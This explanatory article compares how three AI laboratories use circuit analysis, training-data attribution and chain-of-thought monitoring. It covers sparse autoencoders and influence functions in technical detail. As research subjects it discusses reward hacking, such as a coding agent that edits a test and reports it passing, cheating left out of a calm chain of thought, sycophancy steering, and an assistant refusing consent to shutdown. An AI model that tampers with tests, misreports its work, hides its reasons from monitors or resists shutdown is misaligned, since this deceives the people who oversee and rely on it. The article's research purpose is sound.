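# Why Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind weight circuit analysis, data attribution and chain-of-thought monitoring differently

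## Three ways to explain what a model does

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers decide how to train it, but nobody writes the rules it ends up following, and when it behaves unexpectedly, they often cannot explain why. Researchers study this problem in several ways. Circuit analysis traces how parts of the model's internal computation interact to produce an output. Training-data attribution (TDA) estimates which training examples made the model behave as it does. Chain-of-thought monitoring examines the reasoning text that many recent models write before they answer or act.

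Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have weighted these methods differently. Since 2023 Anthropic has invested most visibly in circuit analysis and has published the leading large-scale work on training-data attribution. OpenAI has relied on chain-of-thought monitoring. In 2025 Google DeepMind cut back its research on sparse autoencoders, which pick out concepts inside a model, and turned to cheaper methods. These are differences of emphasis. All three companies had built sparse autoencoders by 2024, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which recommended investment in chain-of-thought monitoring, had co-authors from all three.

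### Text, activations and weights

Nearly all frontier language models use the transformer architecture. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the network turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer typically has two parts: attention, which carries information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total called the residual stream. The numbers the network computes along the way are called activations. The model uses the final numbers at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

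The weights determine what each layer does to the numbers. They are adjustable values, often billions of them, that are set during training. In pretraining, the network predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more probable. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers may give it answers to imitate, or pairs of responses in which one is marked as better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring attempts more likely in future. Every weight is therefore the result of small adjustments from a great many examples, and the finished network holds no record of what it learned from each one.

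A reasoning model is a language model trained with reinforcement learning to write a chain of thought (CoT), a text for its own use, before it answers or acts. One reason this helps is that information in a transformer travels up through the layers and forward through the text, but a result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only as a written token. Korbak and colleagues conclude that any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through the chain of thought, which serves as the model's working memory. Models may also tend to think out loud on tasks they could do without writing anything down, and Korbak and colleagues consider monitoring that relies on this tendency less robust than monitoring that relies on the model needing to write.

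Training gives another reason to take the chain of thought seriously. When developers reward only the final answer, they put no direct pressure on the chain of thought to look good, so it can contain plans that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. It also tends to stay readable, because pretraining on human writing gives the model a strong habit of using words in their ordinary sense.

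### A coding agent that alters a test

A coding agent is a language model with tools for editing files and running programs. Suppose a programmer asks one to fix a function that fails an automated test. After two failed repairs, the agent changes the expected value in the test file to match the function's wrong output, runs the tests again and reports that they pass. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning the score without doing the task the score was supposed to measure.

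This case is common in experiments. For *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In some of these attempts, the model could edit the test file. They set aside 40,552 attempts to evaluate their detectors, and 7,944 of those contained a shortcut. Where the model could edit the tests, 98.2% of the shortcuts involved doing so.

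The programmer in the example may want to know how the agent arrived at the edit, where it learned to make such edits, or whether it meant to cheat. The edit may have been an honest correction, since tests are sometimes wrong and need fixing.

### Looking inside the agent

Circuit analysis starts from features, which are directions or units in the activations that each appear to stand for one recognisable concept. Single neurons make poor features because most of them respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers train a second, sparse network to separate the concepts (the next section explains how). Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a network of this kind, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate a model's MLP layers, and then drew an attribution graph for a single prompt. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features,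 the candidate outputs, and error terms for whatever the features failed to reproduce. The weight of an arrow is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target. In one example, the model completes the acronym of a made-up "National Digital Analytics Group", and the graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the output "DAG".

An analyst studying the coding agent would pick the token at which the agent starts to change the expected value and draw the graph for that token. The graph might show that features for a failing test and for a mismatch between two numbers feed a feature for editing an assertion, and that features related to the bug contribute little. This would be a hypothesis about the mechanism in one run. To test it, the analyst would strengthen or suppress one of the features in the original model and check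 whether the other features and the edit changed as expected from the graph.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the method is approximate. When they replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer test model with their largest substitute network, the next token matched the original model's on 50% of a varied set of prompts that excluded easy cases. Each graph includes a correction that forces agreement on the prompt under study, but the graph's mechanism could still differ from the model's. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so in the coding example the graph could trace information from the test's error message to the edit but would not explain why the model attended to that message instead of the faulty line of code. Nor would it show how the model acquired the mechanism, or how often it operates in other runs.

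An activation probe uses the same activations but needs less computation. It is a small classifier, often linear, that researchers train to detect one property, such as test tampering. Jiang and colleagues combined several probes with simple features of the finished files. On a given programming problem, their detector ranked a shortcut above an honest attempt with a probability of about 0.997, where guessing would give 0.5, and it added 8 milliseconds of delay. The probes alone can produce a score while the agent is still writing. Performance depends heavily on the training labels. On problems with editable tests, detectors trained only on successful cheating scored between 0.133 and 0.650 at ranking attempts to cheat, while detectors trained on all attempts scored between 0.962 and 0.998. These results come from one small model, and another language model supplied most of the labels. A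 probe gives the programmer a number that signals probable tampering but doesn't explain how the tampering came about.

Steering means adding a direction to a model's activations, or subtracting it, to change the model's behaviour. It can test whether the direction has any causal effect. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a case close to the example. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, and derived a direction for each from the activations. They then gave the model coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. Activation along the "desperate" direction rose after each failure and spiked when the model considered cheating. Adding that direction increased the rate of cheating, and adding the "calm" direction reduced it. In the case they describe in detail,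 the model exploited a quirk of the tests without changing the test file, so the experiment is better evidence of why a model takes a shortcut than of why it takes the particular shortcut in the example.

### Looking at the training data

Training-data attribution tries to identify where the habit came from. Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) defines an example's influence as how the trained weights, and with them the output, would change if the training set contained one more copy of it. Retraining the model for every example would measure this directly but take a prohibitive amount of computation. Influence functions estimate it from a single trained model. The estimate still takes a lot of computation because it requires a gradient (the direction in which an example pushes the weights) for every candidate example. Anthropic ran the calculation on models of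 up to 52 billion parameters. A small fraction of the data accounted for most of the influence on a typical output, but each example's share was tiny.

For the coding agent, the result would be a ranked list that might include forum posts about silencing a failing test, articles about AI systems that cheat, or earlier reinforcement learning attempts in which altering a test earned a reward. *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* provides some evidence that such articles can affect a model's behavior. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained a Claude model on synthetic documents that described reward hacking without demonstrating it. After minimal further training, the model tried to overwrite the test function in 0.09% of coding problems, compared with 0.02% for a model that had not seen the documents. Realistic post-training reduced the rate to zero or nearly zero.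 Hu and colleagues call the work preliminary. They also chose the documents in advance, which is much easier than finding the responsible ones in an ordinary training set.

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, did search an ordinary training set. They had found that OLMo 2, an open model, complied with some harmful requests when a harmless formatting instruction followed. They ranked the 378,341 preference pairs from its post-training by how closely each matched this behaviour in the model's activations. Removing 30,000 top-ranked pairs and retraining cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs cut it by 78%. Because the model was retrained, these results are unusually good evidence that the pairs helped cause the behaviour. The experiment also required the complete post-training data and an intermediate copy of the model,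 and a later section considers who can obtain them.

Habits that a model picks up in reinforcement learning look harder to trace. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, used extra rewards to reinforce a nonsense reply in a 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested whether attribution methods could find the rewarded attempts. A control that ranked training steps by gradient size, ignoring the behaviour, did as well as or better than the best attribution method in two of three runs. Rankings of individual attempts changed from run to run. Results from one planted behaviour in one small model are not conclusive, but a reward for passing tests is a likely source of the agent's habit, and attribution has the least evidence of success at this stage of training. Even with a correct list of attempts, the programmer would not know what happened in this run, or why the agent altered this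 test after leaving others alone.

### Reading what the agent wrote

A CoT monitor is a second model that reads the chain of thought, often together with the agent's actions, and flags suspected misbehaviour. In the example, it might flag a passage in which the agent writes that the repair is not working and that changing the expected value would be quicker. The programmer can check that passage without any special training. Korbak and colleagues report that models exploiting flaws in their tasks often write that they are doing so, in phrases such as "Let's hack". The chain of thought is particularly useful for judging intent. The changed file looks the same whether the agent was dodging the bug or correcting a test it took to be mistaken, but the reasoning may differ.

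OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest in an agent's behaviour, and introduces 13 evaluations to measure it. In almost every setting, a monitor with access to the chain of thought did substantially better than one limited to actions and outputs. But monitorability was very low on a task about reasoning that flatters the user.

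A chain of thought can also leave out what drove the behaviour. In Anthropic's steering experiment, adding the "desperate" direction increased cheating, and in some cases the written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. A monitor could still have caught the shortcut in those cases if the text described it, but it would have missed the role of the "desperate" direction. A later section covers how faithfully the text reflects the computation. Reading the chain of thought also won't tell the programmer which training examples produced the habit.

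### How an outsider can judge a laboratory's priorities

None of the three companies publishes its research budget broken down by method, so outsiders have to infer their priorities from other evidence, of which publications are the easiest to count. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that the three companies had published between January 2022 and July 2024, and classed 19 of them (24%) as mechanistic interpretability, the field that includes circuit analysis. The count omits unpublished work and anything released in another form. It probably also overstates interpretability's share of the research because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, companies can publish that work at little risk but have reason to keep some work on resisting attacks private. None of the paper's eleven categories is specific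 to chain-of-thought monitoring or data attribution, and the period it covers ends before OpenAI released its first reasoning model.

System cards, the reports developers publish alongside new models, give some idea of which methods they used in testing. The safeguards a company runs are better evidence of what it relies on, although outsiders mostly know about them from the company's own description. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* lists chain-of-thought monitoring as one layer of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and automated code review. The list doesn't show what each layer costs to run or how much it catches.

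Statements of strategy are more explicit. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It advised researchers to start with the simplest methods, including probing, steering and reading the chain of thought. Nanda (2025) made the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. These statements cover only the team's own work, though, and other groups in the company may spend their money differently.

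Independent assessors also face this problem. In presenting the Foundation Model Transparency Index, Stanford (2025) described the whole industry as "systemically opaque" about training data and training compute, among other topics. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), one institute's safety grades for nine companies are based largely on public material, plus a survey that five of them completed.

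Five explanations, alone or together, could account for the differences between the laboratories. Each has implications that the record can support or contradict.

- On cost, laboratories would choose whichever method answers a question with the least computing and staff time, and work on circuits and training data would shrink wherever a probe or a monitor did the same job.
- If access is what matters, research would follow the inputs a team can obtain (weights, training data, unedited chains of thought), and people outside the laboratories would make different choices from people inside.
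- Product architecture would lead a company whose models reason at length in text to monitor that text, and to lose interest if later designs moved the reasoning into the activations.
- A theory of change is the argument by which a line of research is supposed to reduce risk, and a laboratory that expects dangerous aims to stay out of the written reasoning would fund work on internals even while the practical returns were poor.
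- Public incentives, such as reputation, recruiting and the good opinion of regulators, would give some methods a larger place in a company's publications than in the safeguards it runs.

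## 2020 to 2024: three laboratories build sparse autoencoders

Circuit research began with image models. In March 2020 Chris Olah and five colleagues at OpenAI published the essay *Zoom In*, which argued that researchers could take a trained vision network apart and follow how it combines, for example, detectors for wheels and windows into a detector for cars. Former OpenAI employees, including Olah, founded Anthropic in 2021, and his co-author Shan Carter also moved there. Another co-author, Gabriel Goh, was still publishing on the subject at OpenAI in 2024, so OpenAI kept some expertise in the field.

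At Anthropic, the group turned to transformers and soon had trouble interpreting the MLP layers. In the image model, one neuron had responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call neurons that respond to unrelated inputs polysemantic. An analyst can't tell from such a neuron's activation which kind of input it is responding to.

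### More concepts than neurons

A likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. A layer of 512 neurons can fit only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but it can fit many more that are nearly at right angles. Overlapping directions interfere with each other when several concepts are present, so superposition works only if most concepts are absent most of the time. This is true of text, since few passages involve DNA sequences, Korean and legal citations together. Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks can develop superposition during training when the useful concepts are rare in the data.

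Bricken and colleagues tried to design language models without superposition. They went as far as letting only one neuron be active at a time, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain the result with a network that has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next token in four equally common situations, each with a different next token. If the neuron fires in only one situation, the network can predict the token there with certainty, but in the other three it must split its probability evenly among three tokens. Its average loss, the prediction error that training reduces, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two situations, the network always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires in two situations, which is harder to interpret. The group instead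 left the language model as it was and trained a second network to separate the concepts afterwards.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The second network is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It takes an activation *x*, the list of numbers at one place in the language model, and tries to rebuild it from a few entries in a much longer dictionary of features. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, a Google DeepMind paper, describe the basic version that Anthropic had used:

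1. The encoder compares *x* with a learned pattern for each feature, adds a learned offset, and replaces any negative result with zero: *f* = ReLU(W_enc(*x* − b_dec) + b_enc).
2. The result, *f*, is the sparse code. It has one number per feature, nearly all of them zero, and each of the others gives the strength of an active feature.
3. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results: *x̂* = W_dec *f* + b_dec.
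4. Training adjusts the weights and offsets to reduce the loss, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets its size relative to the error.

Researchers don't specify which concepts the autoencoder should find. They name each feature afterwards, by reading the passages that activate it and checking what happens when they change its strength. The autoencoder could avoid the penalty by making the numbers in the code tiny and the decoder's directions very long, so Bricken and colleagues fixed the length of every direction at one.

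A layer of two neurons is enough to show the calculation. Suppose the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same directions as its patterns, with an offset of −0.2 for each feature, b_dec is zero, and λ is 0.4. Let the activation be (−1.2, 1.6). Multiplying it entry by entry with each pattern and adding gives −1.2, 2 and −0.56. With the offset these become −1.4, 1.8 and −0.76, and the encoder turns the negative ones into zeros, so the code is (0, 1.8, 0). The decoder returns 1.8 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.08, 1.44). This misses the original by 0.12 and 0.16, and the squares of those errors add up to 0.04. Two other codes would have rebuilt the activation perfectly, but their losses are higher:

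| Code | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1.8, 0) | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| (0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| (1.2, 3, 1) | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 |

The code (1.2, 3, 1) works because the three directions cancel out at strengths 1.2, 1 and 1, so adding those strengths to any code leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The activations of two neurons therefore can't show whether one feature was active or all three. The penalty favors codes with few active features, on the assumption that few are active at a time, and the autoencoder will be wrong wherever that assumption is false.

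The penalty also pulls the second feature down from 2 to 1.8. Researchers call this systematic underestimate "shrinkage", and both OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed the design to avoid it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used one calculation to decide which features are active and another to estimate their strength, and applied the penalty only to the first. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) dropped the penalty and kept only the *k* largest numbers in each code. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) set any number below a learned threshold to zero and penalised the number of active features instead of their total strength.

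### From one layer to GPT-4

*Towards Monosemanticity* covered a one-layer transformer, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. OpenAI published its sparse autoencoder work on GPT-4 sixteen days later.

| Work | Published | Language model | Dictionary | Stated scale of training |
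|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues (Anthropic) | October 2023 | One-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons | 512 to 131,072 features | 8 billion activations |
| Templeton and colleagues (Anthropic) | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle layer | 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 features | Model size and some units withheld |
| Gao and colleagues (OpenAI) | June 2024 | GPT-4, one layer five-sixths of the way through | 16 million features | 40 billion tokens |
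| Lieberum and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | November 2024 | Gemma 2: every layer of the 2B and 9B models, selected layers of the 27B model | Over 400 SAEs with over 30 million features in total | 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE; over 20% of GPT-3's training compute |

The dictionary sizes are not directly comparable. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, 65% of the features were "dead", meaning that they never became active over a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million working features. Gao and colleagues, using the same definition, found that up to 90% of features were dead without countermeasures, and reduced the share to 7% in their largest dictionary. OpenAI's dictionary was half the size of Anthropic's but therefore had more working features, nearly 15 million. Google DeepMind's total is spread over hundreds of separate dictionaries, the largest with about a million features,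 and Lieberum and colleagues expected many of the features to overlap.

Google DeepMind also had a different purpose, which was to support research outside industry. Lieberum and colleagues thought the high cost of training a full set of SAEs was limiting that research, so they trained such a set on open models and released the weights. The project saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 22 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. Anthropic and OpenAI had each worked on a single layer of a model that outsiders could not inspect, though OpenAI released its code and a set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small, a much older model.

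The Claude features were often general. A feature for the Golden Gate Bridge responded to the bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the autoencoder had been trained only on text. Others responded to flattery, deception and security flaws in code. Templeton and colleagues also used features to steer Claude's behavior. When a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses", Claude normally replied that the phrase was old. With a feature for sycophantic praise set to five times its maximum, Claude called the user an unmatched genius.

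### What the laboratories hoped for

Anthropic had the most ambitious hopes for safety. Its announcement of *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) presented features as a way to break complex networks into parts people can understand. By 2024 Templeton and colleagues were asking whether interpretability could serve as a "test set for safety", a check on whether a model that appears safe in training will stay safe in use. In one case study they asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do, and Claude replied that it had. A feature for internal conflicts was active just before the reply. When they set that feature to twice its maximum activation, Claude repeated the word and explained that it could not forget it.

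They also argued that training a dictionary takes a lot of compute, but researchers do it once and get millions of features, whereas an activation probe may need its own labelled examples for every concept. A dictionary can also turn up a concept that nobody thought to look for, as it did with the internal-conflict feature. In several case studies, Templeton and colleagues built simple probes from the same few examples they had used to find a feature. They could not interpret any of the probe directions, and most of them failed to steer the model as intended. This was a weak test, because researchers usually train probes on far more data, and Templeton and colleagues left open whether features would have an advantage in practice. Google DeepMind later tested this, as a section below describes.

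OpenAI set out similar aims in *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024). In the short term, it hoped to use features to monitor and steer its models, and planned to test this on frontier models. In the long term, it hoped interpretability would provide strong assurances about how powerful models behave. Lieberum and colleagues listed correcting hallucinations, debugging unexpected behaviour and preventing deception by autonomous agents as aims, but stressed that the technique was still immature.

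### What the scores could not measure

All of these hopes depended on features that accurately describe what the model is doing, but the laboratories mostly measured sparsity and reconstruction fidelity. The sparsity score, L0, is the average number of active features per token, and was below 300 in all three of Anthropic's Claude dictionaries. The usual fidelity score, "loss recovered", measures how well the language model still predicts text when researchers replace its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. The original model scores 100%, and a model with those activations set to zero scores 0%. Bricken and colleagues recovered 79% with the dictionary of 4,096 features that they studied most closely, and 94.5% with one of 131,072.

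The fidelity score is generous because its baseline is the model's performance with the residual stream set to zero, which wrecks its predictions. Even a bad reconstruction looks good in comparison. OpenAI's largest autoencoder scored 98.2%, yet Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4, with the reconstructions inserted, predicted text only as well as a weaker model that would take 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute to train.

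Better reconstruction and sparsity scores do not guarantee more interpretable features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible activation its own entry, which would allow perfect reconstruction with one active feature at a time but explain nothing. Anthropic tried a different sparsity penalty that improved the scores but made the features harder to interpret. At Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and colleagues' design needed half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction. Raters judged 342 features, most of them without being told which design they came from. They rated the new design only slightly higher, and a statistical test could not rule out that the two designs were equally interpretable.

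For *Towards Monosemanticity*, one author assessed interpretability directly by rating features and neurons without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that he could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median feature scored 12, where anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. This is good evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons, but it doesn't show that a reader's description is correct or that the features cover what matters. For example, Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automated test gave a high score to an explanation that was too broad, covering every use of "stop".

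Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check an SAE's features against. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, whose two main goals at the time were to build larger SAEs and to improve its basic understanding of them, looked for a substitute in toy models. The team had difficulty building one type of toy model and found another too simple to be a useful stand-in for a language model.

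The researchers also didn't know what share of a model's features they had found. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of all the features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that finding them all with existing methods would take much more computation than training the model had. OpenAI suggested that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. Missing features matter a great deal for safety assurance, because researchers who rely on a dictionary that lacks a feature for some rare, dangerous plan would get no warning of it.

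### The end of 2024

By the end of 2024, little in the published work suggested that the three laboratories would soon diverge. They also borrowed from one another. Google DeepMind's team modelled its progress updates on Anthropic's and tried to replicate several of Anthropic's training techniques, with mixed results.

OpenAI's SAE paper came from the interpretability group of its Superalignment team. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4* that two of the paper's nine authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company within the month before the paper appeared. In September OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which gave the company a chain of thought to monitor. But its stated plan to try features on frontier models still stood.

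All three laboratories expected the work on features to lead back to circuits. Templeton and colleagues called the study of how features work together a natural next step. OpenAI wrote that much work remained on how a model computes its features and how it uses them. Lieberum and colleagues trained SAEs on every layer of two Gemma models partly so that other researchers could trace circuits through them.

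## 2023 to 2026: training-data attribution, and why it has stayed a small programme

Anthropic published *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues) in August 2023, two months before *Towards Monosemanticity*. The largest model in the study had 52 billion parameters, whereas earlier researchers had not gone beyond 300 million. Anthropic presented the work as a top-down counterpart to circuit research. Researchers would start from behaviour that appears only in large models and work down towards the neurons responsible, and eventually the two approaches would "meet in the middle".

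### The influence of one example

Training looks for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over N examples, J(θ) = (1/N) Σ L(zᵢ, θ). To find the influence of one example z, suppose that it counts slightly more, by an amount ε. The best weights then shift to θ(ε), which minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ). Setting ε to 1/N is the same as adding one more copy of the example. The influence function follows in three steps:

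1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so ∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.
2. Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z, θ) = 0, and therefore dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ). H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
3. Let *f* be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of a particular reply. By the chain rule, *f* changes at the rate −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

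A model with two weights shows why the curvature matters. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 10 in the first weight and 0.5 in the second, and *f* depends equally on both, so that ∇*f* = (1, 1). Example A has the gradient (−2, 0) and example B has (0, −1). Without H, A would score 2 and B would score 1. The influence function instead gives A 2/10 = 0.2 and B 1/0.5 = 2. A has the larger gradient, but the loss on the rest of the data rises steeply when the first weight moves, so that weight hardly shifts. The second weight can move a long way with little increase in that loss.

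### Approximating the curvature

H has one row and one column for every weight. For a model with 52 billion weights, that makes about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store. The time to invert H grows with the cube of the number of weights, and H may not even have an inverse. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well.

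Grosse and colleagues therefore used a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, and added a small positive constant along its diagonal so that it always has an inverse. With this change, the formula estimates how the weights would move if the example counted for more while a penalty kept the weights and outputs close to their current values. That estimate can differ from the result of retraining from scratch.

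Even this matrix is too large to invert directly. Earlier researchers had approximated the calculation iteratively, in up to thousands of steps that each took at least as much compute as a gradient, and had to start again for every output they studied. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which they fit once per model. EK-FAC leaves out interactions between layers, so each layer has its own block of the matrix. It builds each block from two much smaller matrices, which describe how the layer's inputs vary together and how the gradients at its outputs vary together. This step assumes that the inputs and gradients are independent. To reduce the resulting error, EK-FAC finds the main directions of the two small matrices and measures how much the real gradients vary along each combination of them. Inverting the block then only requires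 adding the constant to those measured values and dividing by the results.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, so its full block would have 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC stores about 21 million numbers instead.

On small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, EK-FAC matched the modified counterfactual about as well as the older method, and better than multiplying the gradients without accounting for curvature. Grosse and colleagues did not compare EK-FAC with retraining.

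### What changed with scale

Even with EK-FAC, the researchers still had to compute a gradient for every training passage they wanted to consider, which was a large calculation. They tried two ways of reducing it. First, they used TF-IDF, a keyword search that gives more weight to rare words, to select the 10,000 best-matching passages for each output. This took little compute, but it missed passages that were related in meaning but used different words, which could be the most interesting. Second, they computed each passage's gradient once and compared it with many outputs together. They compressed the outputs' gradients so that hundreds would fit in memory, and scanned at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens each, or about 5 billion tokens.

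Anthropic compared four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. One output it studied was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the most influential training passages shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the reply but were otherwise unrelated. One was about Anglican bishops in the American colonies. For the largest model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer pleads with its crew to stay, and the second described a man trying to survive in a desert. When Anthropic translated the shutdown exchange into Korean and Turkish, the English passages kept more of their influence in larger models.

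These results are evidence about whether such replies come from imitation or planning. Grosse and colleagues found stories and articles about AI systems with similar aims among the most influential passages, but no texts about complex plans, and concluded that the assistant was probably imitating what it had read. They considered this weak evidence against planning, because a model might learn to plan from many examples, each with too little influence to rank near the top.

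Influence was spread across many passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. An influence score of 1 means that adding one more copy of a passage to the training data would multiply the probability of the whole reply by about 2.7, and scores above 0.1 were rare. The estimates were also sensitive to word order. For a request to translate English into Mandarin, one passage of translated sentences scored 0.116 when the English came first and 0.030 when the Mandarin did.

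The study covered only the MLP weights and part of the pretraining data, and its approximation cannot represent changes that need several layers to develop together, such as the formation of a new circuit. It also analysed pretrained models smaller than the assistant whose replies it used. The results therefore help explain how pretraining made such a reply possible, but not why the finished assistant gave it. Anthropic wanted to extend the method to fine-tuning next. Grosse and colleagues expected this to be harder because the outcome of fine-tuning depends heavily on the training algorithm and on what the model learned in pretraining, neither of which the formula accounts for.

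### What a full scan costs

By a common rule of thumb, running a model takes two arithmetic operations per weight per token, and computing the gradient as well brings the total to six. Scanning 5 billion tokens with a 52-billion-parameter model takes about 1.6 × 10²¹ operations. Scanning a trillion tokens would take about 200 times as many, the same as training the model on them once. Grosse and colleagues estimated that a full scan would cost millions of dollars, and without batching, a laboratory would pay that again for every output it wanted to explain.

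A laboratory could avoid recomputing the gradients by saving them, but a single gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 32 gigabytes at full precision. Saving one for each of 365 million passages would take about 12 million terabytes. Later researchers therefore looked for ways to compress the gradients or do without them.

*What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a compression method called LoGra. A layer's gradient is a sum of products between its inputs and the gradients at its outputs. LoGra shrinks both before multiplying them, so it never has to compute the full gradient. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this cuts the compression matrix from 128 terabytes to about 1 gigabyte. On Llama 3 8B and a billion tokens of data, LoGra processed data up to 6,500 times as fast as EK-FAC. It still has to compute a gradient for every passage, but it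 saves them, so each new question takes only one new gradient and a search through the saved ones.

Grosse and colleagues had doubted that heavy compression would work, because dividing by the curvature makes most directions in the weights about equally important. Choe and colleagues, who included Grosse, replied that the constant added to the diagonal already suppresses the directions with little curvature, so compression can drop them with little loss. Their experiments on small models support this. On Llama they checked only whether the top passages resembled the output.

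### Finding a source and finding an influence

Google DeepMind produced the largest test of this approach. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens and searched the entire corpus with a method called TrackStar. They compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers, which reduced the full set of gradients to 87 terabytes. A single gradient pass over the corpus would take roughly half as much computation as training the model, which had seen the corpus twice.

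Chang and colleagues used 5,415 facts, such as the country where a college is located, and looked for the passages that led to the model's answers. TrackStar put a passage stating the fact among its top ten results for 51.5% of the facts. BM25, a standard keyword search that doesn't use the model, did so for 84.5%. But when they gave the model one more training step on a retrieved passage, TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the right answer by 2.11% on average, and BM25's by 0.83%.

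"Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining" concludes that the passages that state a fact are often not the ones that most affect the model's answer. For example, a model might guess a person's nationality from other people with the same first name, so passages about those people would influence its answer. Other results looked like noise, such as a comedy podcast announcement that ranked as the top passage for Cadillac's founding in Detroit. The paper tests a passage's influence by training the model on it for one extra step and measuring how the answer changes. This test favours methods like TrackStar, because a single training step changes an answer roughly in proportion to the similarity between two gradients, which is nearly what TrackStar calculates. It also doesn't show how the model would have answered if the passage had been missing from the start of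 training.

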